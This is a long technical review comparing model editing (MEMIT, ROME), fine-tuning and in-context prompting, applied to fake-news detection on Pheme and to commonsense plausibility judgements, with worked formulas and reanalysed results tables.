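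Small changes in wording matter at this scale. In *Collaborative Evolution*, changing the label words in the examples from "real" and "fake" to "convincing" and "incredible" raised a frozen Llama's accuracy from 58.9% to 60.8%, a larger change than the edits produce without examples. But eight random examples show the model the answer format as well as eight retrieved ones do. If format were the main obstacle, the gain from editing should have jumped with any examples in the prompt. On Pheme, the gain was 1.1 points without examples, 1.2 with random ones and 4.3 with retrieved ones.

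The model may have trained too little. Zhou and colleagues edit one layer with a learning rate of 0.00001 and don't report efficacy on the edited posts. Low efficacy would mean the model hadn't learned even the labels it was edited to give, while efficacy near 100% would mean it had stored the labels of individual posts without learning much that applies to others. The published accuracy figures are compatible with either explanation.

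The second possibility would explain the jump with retrieved examples. Edits and retrieval use the same bank of labelled posts, so the edited model's prompt often contains posts it has already trained on. Whatever the edits stored about those posts might become useful when the posts appear in the prompt. This is speculative, but easy to test by retrieving examples from posts that the edits never used.

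The idea that editing supplies missing news is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues argue that frozen models lack the latest knowledge about new events, but every Pheme event dates from 2014 or 2015. Llama 3 came out in 2024, so years of coverage of Ferguson and Germanwings were available for its training data, and a Wikipedia description of these events adds little. The edits might help more with events after the model's training ended, but neither collection contains any.

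### What the test leaves out

The six settings don't give editing and prompting the same material, since the prompts contain at most eight posts. Zhou and colleagues describe only the examples in the prompts, so it is unclear whether the frozen model also had the entity descriptions. A prompt with a hundred or more examples would be a natural addition, since short posts take up little space.

The comparison also lacks a Llama fine-tuned on the same posts without experts or a router, and any other editor such as MEMIT or WISE. Without these baselines, the gains are not evidence for or against the mixture-of-experts design. RoBERTa's results suggest that plain fine-tuning would be hard to beat. *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026) adds support, finding that small fine-tuned models did better than prompted language models on six of seven deception datasets. On OpSpam, a set of truthful and deceptive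 hotel reviews, a fine-tuned DeBERTa had an F1 of 92.5%, against 59.6% for GPT-4o without examples. The exception was a set of only 121 items, on which GPT-4o with a few examples matched or beat the trained models.

The six-setting comparison has no error bars, although the tables for the full system do. Zeng and colleagues ran the unedited Llama five times on Pheme and found a standard deviation of 1.6 points of macro-F1. The comparison uses a different measure, but if its spread is similar, the gains of 1.1 and 1.2 points could easily be noise. The gain of 4.3 points, about 200 test posts, is much harder to dismiss, and so is the consistent sign of all six differences.

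Finally, there is no locality test, although the router sends every query through two experts.

### Newer models without edits

Llama 3 8B is now a weak model, and later models judge news much better without edits. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test from 737 news events from November 2025. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about the events, human annotators checked the claims, and 18 models labelled each one real, fake or ambiguous. The three labels are almost equally common, so giving the same label every time would be right about 33% of the time.

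On *LiveFact*, with evidence dated up to three days after the event, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is closely related to the model in C2EFND, scored 50.2%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.0% and the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B 82.1%. These better models scored about 30 points higher, a difference several times the largest gain from the edits, though the tasks differ and the claims in *LiveFact* are not posts that people shared.

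Evidence in the prompt makes a similar difference. When the evidence stopped three days before the event, GPT-5.1's score fell to 51.9%. In a second version of the test, the correct answer was "ambiguous" whenever the evidence couldn't settle the claim. With the earliest evidence, this was the correct answer for 84% of claims, so always answering "ambiguous" would have beaten all 18 models, the best of which scored 82.8%.

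*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion after testing 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged. Step-by-step reasoning helped little and web search helped moderately. Putting summaries of PolitiFact's checks in the prompt raised macro-F1 by 233% on average. Those summaries nearly contain the verdict, so the gain mostly measures how well a model uses a good answer it has been given, which is the relevant ability for a publisher with an archive of fact-checks.

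Consumer chatbots now do fairly well on known falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

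Verdicts based on a post's text alone are still unreliable. *MANTIS* (2026) tested four language models on Chinese news items without giving them examples. Their average macro-F1 was 69.5% on the original items. It fell to 51.9% after changes of style, 50.8% after changes of emotional tone and 45.7% after changes to how the item appeared to have spread. Because scores fell this much when only the presentation changed, the models are probably judging presentation as well as content. Editing a model on labelled posts could strengthen this tendency, since the labels come without reasons.

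In Tao and colleagues' comparison on Pheme, the models with the best results used the replies to a post as well as the post itself. One such graph model reached 85.5%, and 87.6% when a language model also scored the chains of replies. These models trained on 70% of the posts, with all five events mixed together, so their task was easier than judging posts about a new event. Still, replies often contain doubts and corrections that the original post lacks, and the C2EFND comparison did not give Llama the replies.

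The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that retrieve evidence and agents that verify in several steps. It also describes how an attacker can change the verdict by planting documents in the collection these systems search. Retrieved examples carry the same risk, particularly in C2EFND, where the prompts can include posts that no person has checked. C2EFND's edits use only human labels, which is a sensible precaution and perhaps the best practical argument for using the edits.

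## The same examples used for training or placed in the prompt

In the fake news study, editing alone did worse than prompting alone. Training may be a poor way to use labelled posts, or the particular edits may have been weak, and the study couldn't separate these explanations. Other researchers have compared training and prompting more directly by giving the same model the same examples, either as training data or in the prompt. They mostly use ordinary fine-tuning, which is close to how C2EFND trains its added layers.

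### Sixteen examples and seven sizes of model

Early comparisons often set a small fine-tuned model against a much larger prompted one. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods on models of the same size. They gave each of seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 labelled examples, either in the prompt or as training data for 40 passes. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

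In two of their datasets, MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In a third, QQP, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. For tests outside the training domain, they used datasets that expose reliance on shortcuts. HANS, for example, contains pairs like "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" (an invented example). A model that answers "yes" whenever the words overlap will get such pairs wrong.

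Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well within the training domain. With prompting, the 30B model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE. On QQP, only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority-class baseline.

Results on HANS depended on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) Mosbach and colleagues kept. When they kept the one that did best within the training domain, fine-tuning on RTE beat prompting by 12 points at 6.7B and 11 at 13B, but was 2 points behind at 30B. Fine-tuning on MNLI was 9 and 8 points ahead at the two smaller sizes and level at 30B. They nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting at 30B both inside and outside the training domain. The out-of-domain claim seems to depend on keeping the checkpoint that did best on HANS itself. With a 13B model trained on 128 examples, they found that 50 labelled examples from outside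 the domain were enough to pick a good checkpoint, but someone with only 16 training examples is unlikely to have another 50 for this purpose.

Their results with another model family, Pythia, are better evidence for fine-tuning. When they chose checkpoints using only in-domain results, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 8 points with the 6.9B-parameter model and by 6 points with the 12B one.

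Haokun Liu and colleagues had already argued for training in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022). Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights. Mosbach and colleagues report that T0, a model Liu's team tuned this way, outperformed GPT-3 prompted with examples. But the two models were different and the tests were all in-domain, so the result is weak evidence about how training and prompting themselves compare. Mosbach and colleagues also tried LoRA, a parameter-efficient method that trains small matrices and adds their product to the original weights. On RTE it did about as well as training every weight.

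### Equal data in newer models

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that natural-language tests can't settle the question, because models may have seen the data before and nobody can say exactly what counts as out of domain. They therefore invented artificial languages, in which a grammar generates strings of tokens. The model is given between 1 and 1,024 of these strings, in training or in its prompt, with no instructions. The researchers then test whether it assigns higher probability to valid strings than to strings with a single error. The score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

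With fine-tuning, all 18 models (0.5B to 13B) eventually scored above 0.99, typically after about 512 strings. Prompting was much less reliable, averaging 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families and only 0.59 for the Llama 3 family with up to 32 strings in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B was in the lowest group. When Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar after the model had learned it, the two methods did equally well, and both handled only the smallest change.

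That last finding is relevant to fake news because each event differs from earlier ones, so fine-tuning's advantage on familiar material may not carry over to a new event. The result is only suggestive, though, because Ghosh and colleagues used models without instruction training and artificial strings that have no meaning for a model to draw on.

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) also tested the combination in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They used Google's Gemma 2 models on 23 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. For the combined method, they trained the model on prompts that contained worked examples, then gave it examples again at test time. The table shows average accuracy.

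| Labelled examples | Method | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| 30 | Both | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| About 150 | Prompting | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| About 150 | Both | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

Prompting does better than fine-tuning with 30 examples, but it doesn't improve with 150, even though Bornschein and colleagues report its best result across prompts of 1 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning improves a lot with the extra examples and overtakes prompting. Prompting's lead at 30 examples also depends on the fine-tuning method. Training the 9B model with LoRA instead of updating all its weights raised fine-tuning from 52.8% to 59.1%, which is above prompting.

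The combination performs best throughout the table, as it did with fake news, but by a much larger margin. One likely reason is that Bornschein and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of prompt it later had to answer, whereas C2EFND's edits train the model on single posts without examples. Using eight-example prompts for those edits would be an obvious improvement to try.

*Contrast Matters* (2026) tested how the choice of examples in those training prompts affected four models on translation, database queries and semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal commands). Models trained with random examples gained little from relevant ones later. Models trained only with close matches did worse on inputs that had no close match, and were more likely to copy an answer from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples fixed both problems. Copying would be a particular risk with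 news, since posts about one event often share both wording and label.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theory of when each method should win, assuming that the examples and the query are independent draws from one task. If all the examples fit in the prompt and the model retains them, the prompt contains everything that training could teach, so fine-tuning can beat prompting only by as much as the model loses through poor use of its context. By this reasoning, much of the 8-point lead at 27B probably reflects a weakness of the frozen Gemma that a better model might not have. The theory also implies that if a small edit's trained weights can't store enough information, fine-tuning never catches up with prompting, however many examples it gets.

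### Which inferences each method supports

The experiments so far mostly test a model on new items of the kind it was shown. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether it can draw conclusions from what it was shown. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, sets of invented facts, either as training data or all together in the prompt. (For the largest sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because long contexts caused interference.)

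The clearest difference was on reversals. One dataset describes two groups of fictional celebrities. In the first group, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...". In the second, both orders appear. The test asks for the name of someone in the first group, given the description. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model erred because it chose names from the second group, which it had seen following a description in training.

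Other inferences gave smaller differences:

- On simple comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous), prompting was better by a smaller margin.
- On syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting was much stronger. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association is enough for some syllogisms and misleading for most.
- In a larger set of facts about 110 linked categories, fine-tuning managed some reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. Prompting was still moderately better.
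- When the model had only one fact about a category, namely which larger category it belonged to, both methods struggled.

This conflicts with Ghosh and colleagues less than it appears to. Fine-tuning seems good at learning what a class of items has in common, which is what a classifier needs. It seems poor at enabling the model to use a single item to answer kinds of questions that weren't in the training text. That weakness matters if an editor asks follow-up questions about the Port Ellery post, such as whether the mayor is still in office.

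Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to close the gap. Before training, they asked a model to write out what followed from the data, and they added its output to the training data. One prompt asked for rewordings and reversals of each sentence. Another put the whole dataset in context and asked for conclusions that linked one document to the rest. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and better on many of the other tests, though the single-fact categories remained hard. People supplied no new information. The added text spelled out conclusions already implicit in the data, so the model could train on them directly.

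The same approach might help label edits. An editor could have the model write rewordings of the Port Ellery post and statements that follow from the post being false, then train on those as well as on "This is a fake news." The model might also write false implications. For example, the bridge may have collapsed even if the report of a resignation "over the bridge collapse" is fake.

### Prompting is not one fixed baseline

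Whether training beats prompting depends on how good the prompt is. In *You Only Edit Once*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of retrieved examples. The TREC task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, the DBPedia task is to classify encyclopaedia entries by category, and the Banking77 task is to classify bank customers' queries by what the customer needs.

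| Model and task | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TREC | 52.8% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 68.8% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DBPedia | 86.1% | 91.8% | 89.9% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Banking77 | 91.1% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TREC | 72.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 93.0% | 95.0% |

On TREC, Llama's score falls by 16 points when the number of examples goes from 8 to 16, while the score of Qwen, a newer model of similar size, rises by 2. Wen and colleagues don't explain Llama's decline, but they left out the chat formatting that Llama was trained with, which may account for part of it.

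On DBPedia, Llama 3 8B Instruct does 19 points worse with eight retrieved examples than with two. C2EFND edits the same model, and the fake news comparison used eight examples in every few-shot prompt. If the DBPedia pattern holds for fake news, a frozen model with two or four retrieved posts might have beaten the edited model with eight. The pattern may well differ on a two-label task. Nobody seems to have run this test, though it would be very easy to run.

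The choice of examples matters even more than their number. Llama scores 8.2% on TREC with one random example and 52.8% with the example most similar to the query. Similarity is an imperfect guide, so Wen and colleagues trained a small model (1.7B parameters) to refine the retrieved set. Given the query, the retrieved examples and some alternatives, the model can keep the set unchanged, delete one example or replace one. Its training reward was 1 if a frozen Llama answered correctly with the resulting set, and 0 otherwise.

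With a single retrieved example, refinement raised average accuracy over three tasks and four models from 81.2% to 88.1%. Most of the gain came from TREC and DBPedia, two of the tasks the small model was trained on. On Banking77, which it had not been trained on, the gains were mostly below 1 point. With Llama on TREC, refinement raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.8% with 8 examples and from 52.6% to 54.8% with 16. A refined set of 16 still does far worse than two examples chosen by similarity alone. For Qwen3.5-9B, refinement added nothing with 8 examples and 0.4 points with 16.

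Wen and colleagues also calculated what a perfect choice of edit would achieve. On TREC with four examples, it would add 26 points for Llama, while their method adds 8. The 26-point figure is probably too high, because it counts a question as correct if any of 53 possible edits leads to the right label, and some will do so by luck.

Results with much longer prompts are mixed. Bornschein and colleagues tested a task in which the model reads a string of 20 binary digits and reports, digit by digit, whether the running count is odd or even. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of strings right with 100 examples in its prompt, and more examples helped. Gemma 2 27B barely reached 2% with 300 examples in its prompt, but got every string right after training on about 100. A long prompt is therefore a fair comparison for training only when the model can use it. All these models are old as of late 2026, and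 current ones may use long prompts much better.

### Turning a prompt into a weight change

Prompting and editing are mathematically related. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for any one token, a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a small change to the block's feed-forward weights.

Let **a** be the attention layer's output for a token when the prompt contains no examples, and let **δ** be the amount by which the examples change that output. W is the first feed-forward matrix, here written to the left of the vector it multiplies. With the examples present, the layer computes W(a + δ). The following change to W gives the same result without them:

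Δ = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because multiplying Δ by a gives Wδ, so (W + Δ)a = Wa + Wδ. For example, let W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), let a = (2, 0) and let δ = (0, 1). Then Wδ = (0, 2), and Δ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The changed matrix W + Δ turns a into (2, 2), the same result as applying W to a + δ = (2, 1).

Δ is a rank-1 matrix, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Dherin and colleagues point out that ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, also makes a rank-1 change. Their main proof covers a simplified block, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the design of Google's Gemma models.

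The formula can't be used directly as an edit, because every token needs its own Δ. In the example, a token with a = (0, 1) would pass through the changed matrix as if nothing had happened, whatever the examples should have done to it. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one change that suits many tokens as well as possible. They run the model on sample inputs with and without the prompt, record aᵢ and δᵢ for each token, and choose the Δ that makes the total squared error Σ‖Δaᵢ − Wδᵢ‖² smallest:

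Δ = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The method does this layer by layer, and also shifts each layer's bias by the average δ. With vectors of length 2, one matrix can usually match two tokens exactly but not three. The same kind of limit applies to the longer vectors in a real model, so the stored change is a compromise between tokens.

The results on Gemma 3 1B varied by task. For adding or multiplying numbers, the changed model without the instruction was as accurate as the original with it (100%), after only ten sample inputs. For translating single words from French to English, its accuracy was 92.7%, against 97.4% with the prompt. For naming capital cities, it was 47.6%, against 79.0%. The method could also store invented word pairs, with 100% recall for four pairs and 91% for 32, but recall fell sharply when the question used a different template.

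Another approach is context distillation, which trains the model to answer without a prompt as it would with one. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, add a term for this to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_FT + λ·KL( p(x | c, q) ‖ p(x | q) )

Here q is the question, c is the context that states the new fact, and KL measures how much the two distributions over answers x differ. If the context makes "fake" 70% likely, the added term pulls the unprompted model towards 70%, while ordinary fine-tuning pushes it towards 100%. Qi and colleagues argue that the softer target reduces overfitting.

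Both methods replace a fixed prompt. Retrieving examples was the best form of prompting in the fake news study, but no single weight change can reproduce its effect because the retrieved examples change with every query.

### Paying once or on every query

Training takes more computation at the start, while examples in the prompt take more on every query. A rough calculation gives the number of queries at which the two totals are equal. Mosbach and colleagues note that 32 RTE examples exceed OPT's limit of 2,048 tokens, so a labelled example takes about 64 tokens or slightly more. Suppose a query also takes 64 tokens.

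With 16 examples of 64 tokens each in the prompt, the model reads 1,088 tokens per query, while a fine-tuned model reads only the 64-token query. Training on the 16 examples for 40 passes takes 16 × 64 × 40 = 40,960 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading one, so the training is equivalent to reading about 123,000 tokens. Fine-tuning saves 1,024 tokens of reading per query, which offsets the computation used for training after 120 queries.

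The break-even point is higher under more realistic assumptions. Bornschein and colleagues tried 15 combinations of learning rate and training length for each task, and 15 training runs like this one would raise it to 1,800 queries. If an editor trains once on 1,000 posts and the alternative is a prompt with eight retrieved posts, training takes the equivalent of 7.7 million tokens and saves 512 tokens per query. Training then breaks even after 15,000 queries, which is few for a large platform but may be more than a small fact-checking team handles in a year.

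Caching also favours prompting, because the computer can store its work on the examples and reuse it if they are the same every time. Caching helps much less with retrieved examples, which are usually better. Refining the retrieved set takes comparatively little time; it added 11% to the total running time in Wen and colleagues' test with one example.

Using a smaller model may save the most computation. In Bornschein and colleagues' results with 30 examples, the 9B model with both training and prompting beat the prompted 27B model by 4 points, at about a third of the computation per token. But training requires some expertise and makes corrections harder. If the fact-checker withdraws the Port Ellery label, deleting it from the pool of examples is quick, whereas correcting a trained model requires another edit or an earlier copy of its weights.

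## Correcting commonsense plausibility judgements

Locate-then-edit methods are more targeted than ordinary fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of these methods on a classification task, using GPT-2 models that judged statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" True or False. Their edits corrected most of the targeted errors but worked much less well on related statements.

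The statements came from two datasets: PEP3k, with 3,062 about physical events, and 20Q, with 5,096 written by people playing "20 questions". The researchers asked the model to judge whole statements rather than complete them, because "People eat" has many correct completions (rice, meat, bread), whereas a fact usually has one.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much each internal vector contributes to an answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* applied it to facts by running the model three times on the same prompt. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the prompt places the Space Needle "in the city of" and the right answer is "Seattle".

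1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally while a program saves its internal vectors. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program puts back the saved vector at one token and layer. In practice it often restores several neighbouring layers together.

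Suppose the restored vector raises the probability to 0.401 (an invented figure). Its indirect effect is then 0.401 − 0.001 = 0.40, out of a total effect of 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. Researchers average these effects over many prompts and look for where they are largest.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the average total effect over 1,000 facts was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers contributed more at this token than the attention layers, with peak effects of 6.6 and 1.6 points. Restoring early vectors lost its effect when the later feed-forward outputs were held at their corrupted values, which suggests that the early vectors work through those feed-forward layers.

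### Deriving the weight change

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, uses this finding to edit a model's weights. It treats the second feed-forward matrix, W, as a key-value store. The key for an edit is the vector that enters W at the chosen token, averaged over prompts that begin with different random text. To find the output W should produce for that key, MEMIT keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the token's internal vector until the intended answer becomes likely.

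Let the columns of K₀ be the keys the layer already stores, and those of M₀ their outputs. If W is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then

W·K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

Now add new keys K with intended outputs M. The best fit to old and new pairs together, W + Δ, satisfies

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + MKᵀ

Subtract the first equation from the second. Writing C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ, and R for the residual M − WK (the gap between the intended outputs and the current ones), gives

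Δ = R·Kᵀ(C₀ + K·Kᵀ)⁻¹

Nobody can list the keys a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ by running a sample of text through the layer, averaging kkᵀ over the resulting keys, and multiplying by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves old outputs better but weakens the edit.

To illustrate the formula, let k = (1, 0), the residual be (2, 0), and C₀ be the identity matrix.

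- R·Kᵀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0).
- C₀ + K·Kᵀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so its inverse has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1).
- Δ therefore has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

Applying Δ to k gives (1, 0), so the edit writes only half the residual. A similar key, (0.8, 0.6), receives (0.8, 0), or 80% of that change, whether or not its answer should change. An orthogonal key, (0, 1), receives no change.

ROME, the earlier single-edit method, would write the whole residual. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the difference: ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the intended output, while MEMIT trades this off against preserving old outputs. ROME's update is

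Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where v is the intended output and C plays the role of C₀. With the same numbers, Δ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so k gets the full (2, 0) and the similar key gets (1.6, 0).

The same arithmetic shows why labels could be harder to edit than facts. Suppose a second edit has the key (0.8, 0.6) and needs the opposite change, (−2, 0), because its statement should become False while the first becomes True. Solving for both edits together gives Δ the rows (1/3, −1) and (0, 0). Each key then gets a change of 1/3 in the right direction, compared with 1 for the first edit alone. With two labels, similar statements with opposite labels are likely to be common, and their edits require conflicting changes to the same weights.

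MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. With three layers, the change to the first is meant to close a third of the gap, the change to the second is meant to close half of what is left, and the change to the last is meant to close the rest.

### The task had to come first

Before editing, Gupta and colleagues tested the untuned GPT-2 XL on plausibility judgements. It scored close to chance, with 51.3% on PEP3k and 51.9% on 20Q. Correcting for how often the model outputs each label word raised the PEP3k score only to 52.9%. Causal tracing showed no localised pattern.

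That is unsurprising, since noise can only slightly lower the probability of an answer the model is guessing, which leaves little for a restored vector to recover. Results on facts fit this explanation. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, split the facts that each of four models knew into thirds by the model's confidence. In Llama 3 8B, restoration at the best location recovered 86% of the lost probability for the most confident third, 65% for the middle third and 73% for the least confident. Recovery therefore didn't rise steadily with confidence, but it was highest for the most confident third in all four models.

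The researchers therefore fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the task first, with 1,225 labelled statements for PEP3k and 2,006 for 20Q. Accuracy on other statements rose to 77.1% and 74.0%, and tracing now showed clear peaks. They made all the edits to these fine-tuned models, so the study tests editing as a way to repair a classifier that had already learned the task through fine-tuning.

They then adapted MEMIT in two ways. First, a fact edit normally acts at the last token of the subject, but plausibility depends on every part of a statement, so they also tried editing at the verb and the object. Second, they considered more choices of layers. MEMIT normally edits a window of five layers ending at the peak of the tracing effect. If the effects in layers 1 to 8 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, it picks layers 1 to 5, whose average is 0.22, even though layers 4 to 8 average 0.38. They tried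 both the window ending at the peak and the window with the highest average, along with shorter and slightly shifted ones, and kept whichever worked best on a validation set.

These changes raised post-edit F1 from 90.5% to 95.1% on the 306 PEP3k validation statements and from 90.3% to 92.3% on 20Q.

### Correcting known errors

For the main test, Gupta and colleagues applied the settings chosen on the validation set to 1,531 new PEP3k statements and 2,548 from 20Q. They compared the edits with two versions of further fine-tuning, one that ran for a fixed number of passes and one that stopped at the checkpoint with the best F1.

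| GPT-2 XL | PEP3k F1 | PEP3k efficacy | PEP3k relapse | 20Q F1 | 20Q efficacy | 20Q relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 76.5% | – | – | 75.8% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, early stop | 80.9% | 50.8% | 9.8% | 77.4% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.9% | 98.9% | 55.3% | 48.0% | 88.6% | 65.0% |
| Edit at subject | 84.7% | 77.2% | 13.0% | 86.5% | 65.7% | 6.9% |
| Edit at verb | 91.9% | 88.3% | 7.0% | 79.0% | 35.9% | 7.1% |
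| Edit at object | 86.7% | 72.8% | 9.0% | 88.1% | 76.6% | 8.2% |

The best PEP3k edit, at the verb, raises F1 by 15 points, but the edits used the correct labels for the model's errors on the test set. The percentages imply that the model began with 360 errors and 1,171 correct verdicts. The verb edit corrected 318 of the errors and made 82 of the correct verdicts wrong. Correcting the model's verdicts with a lookup table of the same 360 labels would have scored 100%. The only test statements not used for editing were those the model already judged correctly, so accuracy on them could only fall. The gain therefore shows only that MEMIT can store a few hundred labels with modest side effects on similar statements.

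The fine-tuning baseline was also at a disadvantage because it trained only on the model's errors. In a two-label task, the correct label for an error is the opposite of the model's current verdict, so the model can fit all the errors by learning to reverse its verdicts. Fixed-length fine-tuning seems to have done this to a large extent, correcting 356 of 360 errors but spoiling 647 of 1,171 correct verdicts. Its settings also came from a validation set with only 70 errors, so the same number of passes over 360 errors meant about five times as many weight updates. MEMIT uses C₀ to protect old outputs. Adding statements that the model already judged correctly to the fine-tuning data would have given similar protection and made the baseline fairer.

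Early stopping used the test statements to choose the checkpoint, which gave fine-tuning one advantage. Fine-tuning still did worse than the best edit, by 11.0 points on PEP3k and 10.7 on 20Q.

The 20Q margin slightly overstates the advantage of editing. On the validation set, the subject was the best place to edit, with an F1 of 92.3% against 91.1% for the object. Choosing the subject on that basis would have given 86.5% on the main test, 9.1 points above fine-tuning. The verb was the best place to edit on PEP3k but the worst of the three on 20Q, so no single token is a safe default for judgements.

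The smaller GPT-2 Large gave similar results, with the best edits reaching 89.1% on PEP3k and 84.6% on 20Q.

Gupta and colleagues ran no in-context baseline. They didn't put labelled examples in the prompt of the untuned or fine-tuned model, or try retrieving corrected statements. Their results therefore favour editing over one kind of further fine-tuning, but don't show whether it beats prompting. They also didn't check for broad damage to the model's other abilities, a known risk of making many edits.

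### Related statements

New statements related to the edited ones are a better test of what the model learned. The researchers took 265 PEP3k statements that both GPT-2 models had got wrong and asked GPT-3 to write variations. The verdict on some variations should change with the edit. These include "Dirt absorbs oil", full paraphrases, and steps in the reasoning such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil". The verdict on others, such as "Rocks absorb oil" and "Soil absorbs fire", should stay the same. The researchers built a similar set for 20Q from 381 errors.

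After the verb edit on PEP3k, accuracy on the affected statements rose only from 26.5% to 46.3%. The share of unaffected statements that kept their verdict fell from 100% to 58.2%.

Accuracy on the affected statements starts so low because they are variations on errors. Changing verdicts at random would therefore raise it. If a program reversed a random share q of all verdicts, its accuracy on the affected PEP3k statements would be

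0.265·(1 − q) + 0.735·q

For the verb edit, q, the share of unaffected verdicts that changed, is 0.418. The formula gives 46.2%, which is almost exactly the edited model's score. The last column below gives the results of the same calculation for the other methods.

| Dataset and method | Unaffected verdicts kept | Affected verdicts correct | Affected verdicts correct with random reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
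| PEP3k, early-stopped fine-tuning | 77.1% | 41.2% | 37.3% |
| PEP3k, fixed-length fine-tuning | 25.9% | 77.8% | 61.3% |
| PEP3k, edit at subject | 72.7% | 45.4% | 39.3% |
| PEP3k, edit at verb | 58.2% | 46.3% | 46.2% |
| PEP3k, edit at object | 58.0% | 43.7% | 46.3% |
| 20Q, early-stopped fine-tuning | 87.0% | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| 20Q, edit at subject | 79.1% | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| 20Q, edit at object | 84.3% | 49.2% | 37.7% |

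Editing looks distinctly better on 20Q, where the object edit beats random reversals by 11 points and leaves 84% of the unaffected verdicts unchanged. On PEP3k, the verb edit has the best F1 on the main test but, on average, shows no sign of distinguishing affected statements from unaffected ones. On both datasets, every edit has below 50% accuracy on affected statements, slightly worse than random guessing would achieve on those statements alone.

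GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector at a verb can't depend on the object that follows. "Soil absorbs oil", "Soil absorbs grease" and "Soil absorbs fire" all produce the same key at "absorbs", and an edit there affects all three. This explains a pattern that the averages don't show. When a synonym replaced the object, accuracy after the verb edit rose from 23% to 71%. But when the object was replaced with one for which the verdict should not have changed, only 57% of verdicts stayed the same. Replacing the verb with a synonym changes the key, and accuracy there rose only from 23% to 34%.

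Full paraphrases improved from 34% to 37%, and reasoning steps stayed at 31%. Factual edits carry over to paraphrases much better. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 factual edits in GPT-J, which then gave the intended answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases. However, models with factual edits have trouble with negation and true-or-false questions.

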